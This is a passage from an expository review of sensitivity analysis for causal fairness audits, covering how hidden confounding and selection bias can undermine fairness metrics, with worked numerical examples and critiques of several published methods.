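Kilbertus and colleagues apply this idea to counterfactual fairness. Their assumed model has the arrows described earlier for the law school data, and independent noise terms for GPA and LSAT score. Their confounded model has the same arrows, but the noise terms have a correlation p. They calculate how unfair a predictor built on the assumed model would be if the confounded model were true:

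1. Fit the assumed model, compute each student's noise terms, and train a predictor on them.
2. Choose a value of p and fit the confounded model.
3. Use the confounded model to compute the scores each student would have had with a different race.
4. Compute noise terms from those scores with the assumed model's equations, as an unsuspecting school would, and predict again.
5. Square the difference between each student's two predictions and average over all students.

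They call the result *counterfactual unfairness*. In the earlier linear example, an analyst left A out of one regression, and changing A then shifted the estimated noise by 0.44. A predictor that outputs this estimate has a counterfactual unfairness of 0.44², or about 0.2. Halving the correlation between the true noise terms, from 0.5 to 0.25, would cut the unfairness to a quarter, about 0.05.

For two noise terms, the algorithm repeats these steps over a grid of values of p. With more variables, the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all, and some are impossible. For example, if one noise term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other. The second algorithm therefore searches for the set of correlations, all within a chosen limit, that makes the unfairness largest. It improves step by step from a starting point and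 can stop at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

On the law school data, unfairness jumps as the correlation moves away from zero, rises only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rises faster again. Negative correlations increase unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the model's form causes the initial jump and that numerical instability causes the final rise.

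They find the same pattern in a 2014 survey of UK National Health Service (NHS) staff. The predictor estimates an employee's health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. Race is the protected attribute, and all three satisfaction scores may share hidden causes.

The curves may be a poor measure of confounding's effect, so the plateau doesn't necessarily mean that strong confounding is hardly worse than weak confounding. Both graphs include every possible arrow among the protected attribute and the features. As the earlier example showed, an equation that includes both A and the other score can absorb the confounding, so that the errors in its coefficients cancel. If the equations are flexible enough and the analyst doesn't penalize large coefficients, the measured unfairness is zero at every correlation. Kilbertus and colleagues do penalize them, and the penalty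 may have produced much of the unfairness they measured.

On both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used every variable and one that left out race. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the ordinary predictors did not go through the five steps above. Their unfairness score is instead the average squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's on the actual data. A predictor that gives everyone the same grade would score badly on this measure, even though it is perfectly counterfactually fair.

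The method also assumes *additive noise*, meaning each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term. This excludes the sign-flipping equation for LSAT scores. The method covers only confounding among the features, not a hidden cause such as family wealth that differs by race. If either assumption fails, a predictor could look fair at every correlation and still be unfair.

### Confounding that involves the protected attribute

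Schröder and colleagues presented a framework at the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference that covers hidden causes A shares with the outcome, the mediator or the observed confounders. It bounds the direct, indirect and spurious effects rather than counterfactual unfairness, and it doesn't require additive noise.

It does rule out a hidden cause shared by the mediator and the outcome, such as U in the earlier linear model. U was equally common in both groups, so the correct value of Γ was 1. At that value, the method would give the false direct effect of −0.5 as exact.

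Let p be the probability of belonging to group a among people with the same observed confounders z. For a hidden factor U, Schröder and colleagues assume that

1 / [(1 − Γ)·p + Γ] ≤ P(u | z, a) / P(u | z, do(a)) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)·p + 1/Γ].

The numerator is how common each value of U is in group a. The denominator is how common that value would be if everyone with confounders z were put in group a. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) explains that the denominator equals P(u | z) because U affects A and not the other way round.

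With Γ = 2 and p = 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.33. If 30% of people with the same confounders have a parent who has been in prison, the share in group a is between 20% and 40%. At either extreme, the share is 20% in one group and 40% in the other, twice as high, as in the first example.

The formula above follows the paper's main theorem because the upper limit printed in the paper's definition appears to be wrong. With Γ = 1 and p = 0.5, that limit would be 0.67, which would exclude the case of no confounding.

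The same Γ allows larger departures in a small group. If p = 0.1, the ratio at Γ = 2 can range from 0.53 to 1.82, because a tenth of the population can be quite unusual without moving the overall average much.

### From nested counterfactuals to bounds

This limit applies to simple interventions, which set A to one value for everyone, but the direct effect involves Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under A = 1 with the mediator a person would have had under A = 0. Schröder and colleagues therefore break such nested counterfactuals into simpler parts. For each mediator value, they need to know how common that value would be under A = 0, and how often the outcome would occur if everyone had A = 1 and that mediator value. They then subtract what the data show and bound the rest.

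The benefit example illustrates the subtraction if everyone has the same mediator value. At Γ = 2, the success rate would be between 45% and 70% if everyone belonged to group 1. The half of the population already in group 1 succeeds 60% of the time, which contributes 30 percentage points to that rate. The other half must contribute the remaining 15 to 40 points, so group 0 would succeed between 30% and 80% of the time if its members belonged to group 1. Group 0's actual success rate is 40%, so its direct effect is between −10 and 40 points. With several mediator values, the method repeats this calculation for each one and averages the results.

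### Training against the worst case

Schröder and colleagues also use their bounds to train a neural network. The network minimises prediction error while ensuring that none of the three effects can exceed a chosen size, in either direction, at the assumed Γ. They call this model "fair robust" and compare it with a standard model and with a "fair naïve" model, which limits the same effects without allowing for hidden confounding.

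The table shows their results for simulated data in which A and the outcome share a hidden cause. The effects are bounds averaged over five runs. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
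| Fair naïve | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Fair robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The robust model does best on fairness, but its advantage over the naïve model is small, about the same size as the standard deviation of the naïve model's direct effect between runs (0.05). The test also favours the robust model because it measures the quantity that only that model, of the three, was trained to limit.

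Accuracy drops more in other settings. At the next level of confounding, the robust model's accuracy falls to 0.52, while the other two models stay at 0.80. A model that predicts the same thing for everyone has no direct, indirect or spurious effect, so some of the robust model's fairness there may come from making nearly the same prediction for everyone.

An auditor can calculate the direct effect of a prediction model on members of a group without bounds, by changing the recorded value of A for each member, leaving the other inputs alone and running the model again. Hidden confounding doesn't affect this calculation, so the standard model's range of 0.06 to 0.14 is wider than necessary, although Schröder and colleagues describe their bounds as the narrowest possible. The indirect and spurious effects can't be calculated this way, because nobody observes the mediator values that people would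 have had in the other group.

### The prison sentence study

Schröder and colleagues also apply their method to data on drug offenders from a US survey of prison inmates. The models predict sentence length, with race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute and prison history as the mediator. They set Γ to 2 and treat citizenship and relatives' imprisonment as hidden. The standard model predicts much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model predicts similar sentences for both groups.

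Nobody knows the true causal effects in these data, so the study cannot show that the robust model is fair. We would also expect similar predictions for the two groups with or without hidden confounding. The observed gap between the groups is made up of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, so a model that pushes all three towards zero must close the gap. A method that aimed only for demographic parity would also lead to similar predictions.

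The robust model's mean squared error was 4.96, about 53% higher than the standard model's 3.24. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 during training increased the error only slightly, so most of the difference between the two models comes from the fairness constraints rather than the allowance for confounding.

### Choosing the strength

A guarantee of this kind is conditional on Γ. At Γ = 2, the effects are guaranteed to stay within the chosen limits if no hidden type is more than twice as common in one group as in the other. This assumption is weaker than assuming no confounding, but anyone who relies on it must still justify the choice of 2.

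Schröder and colleagues suggest two approaches. An analyst who knows the field may be able to argue that the hidden confounding is no stronger than some multiple of the confounding from a measured variable. Otherwise, the analyst can raise Γ until the range includes zero and report that value.

Comparing hidden confounders with measured ones is called *benchmarking* or *calibration*. The analyst leaves out a measured variable, as if it were hidden, and sees how much the result changes.

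Sensitivity analysis can show that some conclusions from a dataset are more robust than others. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) studies a health gap between Black women and White men, and estimates that equal education would close 37% of it. The unmeasured factor is experience of discrimination, which the benchmark assumes affects health as strongly as education does among White men. Under that assumption, a second parameter would have to reach 0.21 to cancel the estimated benefit of equal education, but 0.35 to cancel the gap that would remain, so the claim that a gap would remain is more robust.

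In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) use sensitivity analysis to check a finding of unfairness in 2.2 million police stops in New York. They estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon from all the recorded information, then compare search rates between people with the same estimated risk, which reduces included variable bias. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and this result appeared robust to substantial hidden confounding.

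*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) assumes that hidden confounding is at most a stated multiple of measured confounding. Suppose an audit finds that a bank approves women 10 percentage points less often than men with the same age, income and savings. Leaving age out of the adjustment raises the estimated gap to 12 points, and leaving out either income or savings instead raises it to 11. The largest change is 2 points, so a hidden factor would have to shift the estimate five times as much as age does to explain the whole gap.

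But income and savings may contain much the same information, so when the analyst drops one, the other still adjusts for much of the same confounding. If dropping both raises the estimate to 18 points, the change is 8 points. A hidden factor would then need to matter only 1.25 times as much as the two together. An institution could report whichever multiple suited it, and McClean and colleagues warn that the choice of variables makes the multiple open to abuse. They also note that measured confounding is itself an estimate. Accounting for its uncertainty can make a conclusion look more or less robust.

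Even a sound benchmark against measured variables doesn't limit how strong the hidden confounder can be. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that such a limit would require the strong assumption that the hidden variable resembles the measured ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) also warns that benchmarking cannot rule out omitted confounders. For some questions, the comparison itself is hard to make. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, for example, cannot benchmark its sensitivity parameters directly and uses related ones that are expected to be more conservative.

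In fairness audits, hidden variables may not resemble measured ones, because the law can keep an important variable out of the data. Schröder and colleagues describe a bank that must not discriminate against immigrant workers, in a country that forbids it to record race. Race may affect both immigration status and credit history, and it could easily matter more than anything the bank does record.

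A large Γ can also correspond to only a small bias, because Γ limits the most extreme difference between the groups. Suppose 1% of group 1 have a hidden trait that nobody in group 0 has, and the groups are otherwise alike. Γ is then infinite, but the trait can bias the average effect by only about 1 percentage point. McClean and colleagues also consider models that limit the average amount of confounding, under which this trait would count as a minor problem.

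### Basing compliance rulings on sensitivity analysis

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (September 2026), Kareem and Çeliktaş proposed tying regulatory rulings to results of this kind. Before using a model, an institution would publish a causal graph that marks each route from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden. An audit would then estimate the *Causal Harm Rate*, the share of people whose decision would change if the protected attribute changed along the forbidden routes only. In their tests, a rate above 5% counted as a violation.

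The audit also adds a hidden yes-or-no confounder to the model at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and re-estimates the Causal Harm Rate at each. In one simulation, a lender discriminates directly against women, and the rate is 43%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays above about 21% at all four strengths, so the ruling of "NonCompliant" stands. On the German Credit data, where the graph includes a direct effect of sex, the rate is 20.4% and the lower end stays at or above 17.2%.

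These tests concern lenders that fail. Kareem and Çeliktaş report no such profile for a lender that passes, although a finding of fairness is usually easier to overturn. A regulator could demand the same robustness in both directions by granting a pass only if the upper end of the interval stays below 5% at every strength tested. It would also have to choose which strengths to test. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not compare their maximum strength of 1.5 with any measured variable, and this maximum is not on the same scale as Γ.

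An incorrect graph is a more serious problem. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the direct arrow from gender to the lending decision, the Causal Harm Rate for the same discriminating lender fell from 43% to 1.2%, well under the threshold. The institution that publishes the graph has an obvious incentive to leave that arrow out. Kareem and Çeliktaş recommend careful modelling and expert checks. A regulator could also change the recorded gender in each application and rerun the model, which would reveal direct use of gender regardless of the published graph.

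Zanna and colleagues argue that sensitivity analysis can describe uncertainty but cannot determine what an institution is entitled to claim or what it should do. A fairness finding may hold at every strength of hidden confounding tested and still leave a risk that a regulator considers unacceptable.

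## How much selection can a fairness audit tolerate?

Sensitivity analysis also works for selection. The auditor raises the assumed share of people missing from the data until the conclusion fails in the worst case. The share at which it fails depends on the fairness metric.

Suppose 10% of each group is missing from the data, and the auditor knows nothing about these people. Among the rest, 50% receive a favourable prediction and 10% have a positive outcome. The model gives a favourable prediction to 80% of those with a positive outcome.

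Of every 100 group members, 90 are in the data and 45 of them have a favourable prediction. The 10 missing people could add between 0 and 10 more, so the group's true rate of favourable predictions is between 45% and 55%. The true-positive rate depends on far fewer people. Only 9 of the 90 have a positive outcome, and the model is right about 7.2 of them on average. If all 10 missing people also have a positive outcome, the true-positive rate could be as low as 7.2/19 = 38% or as high as 17.2/19 = 91%.

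| Metric | Share of the data it uses | Observed value | Possible true value | Missing share that still guarantees a gap of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 100% | 50% | 45% to 55% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 90% | 47% | 42% to 53% | 9% |
| Positive outcomes among favourable predictions | 50% | 16% | 13% to 31% | 5% |
| True-positive rate | 10% | 80% | 38% to 91% | 1% |

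If a share s of the group is missing and a metric uses a share d of the people in the data, the range has width s / [s + (1 − s)·d]. The last column assumes that the two groups have equal values in the data and that the same share of each is missing.

The missing people may instead come mostly from one group. Suppose the data contain 90 people, 9 of them from a minority, and another 10 people are missing, all from that minority. More than half of the minority is then missing, and its rate of favourable predictions could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

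The bounds are narrower when the auditor has the missing people's files. A bank with selective labels can run its model on refused applicants, so it knows their predictions but not their outcomes. It therefore knows the overall rate of favourable predictions exactly. If half of the missing 10% receive a favourable prediction, the true-positive rate is between 51% and 87%.

### The sensitivity of common metrics

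Fawkes and colleagues generalize this kind of calculation in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor needs each person's protected attribute, outcome and prediction, but not the features behind the prediction. A causal graph describes how people enter the data, with one hidden variable representing all the features. As with the response types described earlier, a solver searches the compatible models for the highest and lowest values of the metric. If the solver stops early, its bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

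Their survey of benchmark datasets shows how common selection bias is. The bank marketing data cover only customers who answered the phone. A crime dataset omits many Midwestern communities because of a controversy over how rape statistics were reported. Universities would apply an admissions model to all applicants, but can train it only on the students they accepted. The earlier figure, that 85% of the datasets have selection bias, doesn't quite fit a total of 14. It matches 11 of 13, and the appendix marks 11 of 12, but the large majority are affected on any count.

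They then trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints, and averaged the worst cases. Demographic parity was the most robust metric. Equal false-positive and false-negative rates were more fragile. Equalised odds was more fragile still, because it was measured as the larger of the gaps between groups in those two rates. Predictive parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group, was generally the most fragile.

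The ranking of metrics by fragility varied between datasets. Predictive parity for favourable predictions was notably fragile on Adult and COMPAS, while predictive parity for unfavourable predictions and parity of false-negative rates tended to be the most fragile on German Credit and the law school data. Small categories, which cause the problem in the example above, explain only part of this variation. Predictive parity for favourable predictions was more fragile on imbalanced data, but imbalance made almost no difference for unfavourable predictions.

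Missing data can distort a fairness audit more when some outcome labels are also wrong. On Adult, Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier to satisfy equalised odds, then allowed up to 5% of the population to be missing and up to 5% of the outcome labels to be wrong. In the worst case, the equalised odds gap reached its maximum possible value. Such small percentages can have this effect when few people in a group have a positive outcome. Suppose a group makes up a third of the records, as women do in Adult, and a tenth of its members have a positive outcome. Those people are only 3.3% of the records, so label errors of 5% could put the group's true-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 100%.

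Selection bias and hidden confounding together widened the range by roughly the sum of their separate effects for false-positive and false-negative rates, but by less than that sum for predictive parity.

These are worst-case results about group metrics. They don't show that a classifier that passes an equalised odds test usually fails in the population, and they don't identify the cause of a disparity. An auditor who knows something about the missing people can often rule out the worst case. For instance, if a person's chance of being missing depends only on their group and outcome, each group's observed true-positive rate is correct however many people are missing.

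But such an assumption can determine the audit's result by itself. Fawkes and colleagues show this with COMPAS, where the label is recorded reoffending, which leaves out people the police don't catch. Suppose 100 people reoffend, the model misses 30 of them, and police catch 60 without regard to anything the model uses. On average, the model misses 18 of those 60, so the observed false-negative rate matches the true rate of 30%. If police are more likely to catch the people the model flags, the observed rate is too low. Fawkes and colleagues recommend running an analysis with few assumptions first, so that the auditor can see which later assumption narrows the range.

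*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) also avoids specifying the selection process in full. It bounds how well a model trained on selected patients will perform in the intended population, and tests the bound on simulated data and hospital records. The bound does not cover causal fairness.

### Causal metrics under selection

In an appendix, Fawkes and colleagues apply their method to three causal measures: the total effect, the spurious effect, and the proportion of people whose prediction would change if A changed, which is zero for a counterfactually fair predictor. All three have a linear relationship with the missing share.

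The share of changed predictions shows why. If the prediction would change for 4% of the people in the data and 10% of the population is missing from the data, the share for the whole population lies between 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and 3.6% + 10% = 13.6%. If the prediction would change for nobody in the data, it would change for at most 10% of the population.

Counterfactual fairness looks about as robust as demographic parity in this experiment, but the experiment assumes that the value of counterfactual fairness is already identified. Fawkes and colleagues repeat the 2022 ignorability work's warning that ordinary causal graphs misdescribe the people in most fairness datasets. In their selection graph, A also shares no hidden common cause with any other variable. The straight line therefore shows how much the missing people could change a known value, but not how wrong the value for the people in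 the data might be.

### Why separate corrections can fail

Suppose a firm hires 80% of applicants with a referral and 20% of those without one, whatever their group. It doesn't record referrals, and it has lost the files of half the group 1 applicants without a referral.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a referral | 80 | 60 |
| Applicants without a referral | 40 | 60 |
| Hired, among all applicants | 72 of 120 (60%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
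| Hired, among surviving files | 72 of 120 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |

An auditor who corrects only for the lost files recovers the rates of 60% and 50%, and reports that the firm disadvantages group 1 by 10 points. A second auditor corrects only for referrals, using a survey of all applicants. The survey shows that referrals alone should put group 1 behind by 10 points. Since the files show no gap, the second auditor concludes that the firm favours group 1 by 10 points. Both auditors are wrong, because the firm treats the groups alike.

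The two corrections would cancel here if added together, but adding them fails in the earlier lending example. An analysis of confounding alone has nothing to correct there, because good and poor risks were equally common in both groups of applicants. An analysis that lets selection depend only on recorded information also has nothing to correct, because the recorded applications were all identical. The corrections therefore add up to zero, which leaves the whole 20-point error that arose because officers used the hidden information to select borrowers in one group and not the other.

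In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested separate and joint corrections on simulated data based on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma. The data had a hidden confounder, two kinds of selection, and errors in the recorded exposure and outcome. With no correction, the estimated effect had a bias of about 51%. Correcting only for the confounder left the bias at 51%, and correcting for either kind of selection alone left it at 47% or 51%. Correcting only for errors in the outcome made the bias about ten times as large. Correcting for all the problems together reduced the bias to about 5%.

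The joint method fills in each person's hidden confounder, true exposure and true outcome at random, using assumed probabilities. It then weights each person by the inverse of their assumed chance of entering the data and runs an ordinary regression. Repeating this with different assumed values gives a range of estimates.

The 5% figure depends on having the right bias models and parameters, which in practice an analyst must take from outside studies or experts. In the real asthma data, the joint and separate corrections gave only slightly different results. Measurement errors probably caused much of the bias in the simulation, so the simulation is weaker evidence about how confounding and selection interact. The method also estimates an average effect, which is not enough to establish counterfactual fairness.

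### Telling selection from confounding

An auditor who knew which problem was present could look for the right remedy. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the problem by comparing an observational study with a randomised trial of the same treatment.

The first step is to estimate the bias for each type of patient, which is the difference between the outcomes of treated patients in the trial and in the observational study. The second is to check what becomes harder to predict where the bias is large. Suppose half of one type of patient have a hidden trait that raises both the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. In the trial, 50% recover with the treatment. In the observational study, 80% of treated patients have the trait, so 68% recover, and the bias is 18 points. Treatment is also hard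 to predict for these patients, because half of them get it. If the trait doesn't affect treatment for another type of patient, there is no confounding bias, and treatment may be much easier to predict.

Different sources of bias leave different patterns, shown here as the covariance between the size of the bias and the unpredictability of each variable.

| Source of bias | Selection | Treatment | Outcome |
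|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trait is more common in one study population | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| A hidden trait affects treatment and outcome | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| A hidden trait affects selection and outcome | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Treatment and outcome affect selection | Generally not zero | Generally not zero | Generally not zero |

Demirel and colleagues apply this to the Women's Health Initiative, where observational data suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease and stroke, but a trial found that it increased the risk. Earlier research had traced much of the conflict to selection, since women who had a heart attack or stroke early in the therapy were less likely to enter the observational treatment group. The three covariances fit that explanation. When the researchers restricted the treatment group to women who started the therapy shortly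 after enrolling, the signals for selection and treatment shrank. When they hid two confounders, age and menopausal status, the signals for treatment and outcome rose.

The signal for the outcome did not fall after the correction, possibly because the women in the two studies also differed in some hidden way. Mixed causes like these are a problem for fairness audits, where a hidden confounder and a hidden cause of selection may both be present. All three signals could then be positive, which can also happen when treatment and outcome affect selection. The theory assumes a particular model of how the data arise, and the method does not cover measurement error.

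The data requirements are a larger obstacle. A fairness audit would need records of ordinary decisions and an experiment that randomises A, which rules out claims about race from birth because it can't be randomised. The selection signal also requires recorded traits for the people who were left out.

### Representing selection as a hidden common cause

An auditor who can't separate selection bias from hidden confounding can represent both in the same way. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) proves that a two-headed arrow in a causal graph can stand for unobserved selection as well as for a hidden common cause.

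Their example is a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery and its starter both work. Suppose each fails independently in 10% of all cars. Then 19% of cars fail to start, and the starter works in 9 out of every 19 of them. If the mechanic replaces the battery in every car he sees, 47% of them will start. A model of all cars, with no link between battery and starter, would predict 90%. A model with a two-headed arrow between them, and the right probabilities, gives the correct 47% without describing how the cars came to the garage.

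Methods designed for hidden confounders can therefore cover some kinds of selection, as long as the conclusions concern only the people in the data. When a variable affects selection, as A usually does in fairness data, changing it would also change who enters the data. The converted model leaves out this change and gives only the outcomes that the people now in the data would have had under a different A. Those outcomes are usually the right quantity for a claim about how an institution treated its actual applicants.

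Chen and colleagues mention fairness as a possible application but do not develop it. The conversion adds the arrows that the standard fairness model excludes. If A and a test score both affect who applies, the converted graph has a two-headed arrow between A and the score. If the outcome also affects selection, two-headed arrows can link A, the score and the outcome.

Selection can undermine a finding of unfairness while leaving an undecided case undecided. Bhadane and colleagues argue that allowing for selection would not change their verdict on Berkeley, because the data already fit a model with no direct effect and selection only adds more models that might explain them. But allowing for selection would make a violation of their inequalities less conclusive. Suppose a university with one department admits 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but its records have lost 40 of the rejected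 men and 40 of the admitted women. The records show that 83% of men were admitted and 83% of women were rejected. These add up to 167%, above the limit of 100%, although the department treated both sexes alike. Bhadane and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of selection to future work.

### The missing joint guarantee

No published method appears to guarantee a causal fairness measure when hidden confounding and selection may both be present, and the closest methods each leave out something essential.

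| Work | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes and colleagues (2024) | Bounds on fairness metrics under selection and label errors | Hidden causes shared with A |
| Rho and colleagues | Bounds on causal fairness measures under hidden confounding | Selection |
| Schröder and colleagues | Worst-case direct, indirect and spurious effects at a chosen strength of confounding | Selection, and hidden causes shared by mediator and outcome |
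| Wijesuriya and colleagues | A joint correction of an average effect | Fairness measures, and a way to learn the bias parameters from the data |
| Demirel and colleagues | A diagnosis of which bias is present | A correction or a guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues | One graph for both problems | Worked fairness bounds, and people outside the data |

Some of these pieces could fit together. An auditor could add two-headed arrows for selection to the graph and calculate c, the largest possible share of people in the data whose prediction would change if A changed. If a share s of the population is missing, the prediction would change for at most

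(1 − s)·c + s

of the whole population. With c = 5% and s = 10%, the limit is 14.5%.

It is hard to get a useful value of c. When Wu and colleagues allowed a hidden confounder of any strength, all their ranges had a width of 1, which would leave c close to 100% in many cases. Limiting the strength of confounding would lower c, but the limit would have to cover the dependence that selection creates as well as ordinary hidden causes. Outside data on the confounder in the full population would not be enough to set that limit. In the hiring example, a survey of all applicants would find referrals in two thirds of group 0 and half of group 1, but in the surviving files the share is two thirds in both groups.

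The value of s depends on which population the claim covers. If a bank keeps every application, s may be close to zero for a claim about everyone who applied. For a claim about being born into a different group, s is close to 1 and the formula guarantees almost nothing.
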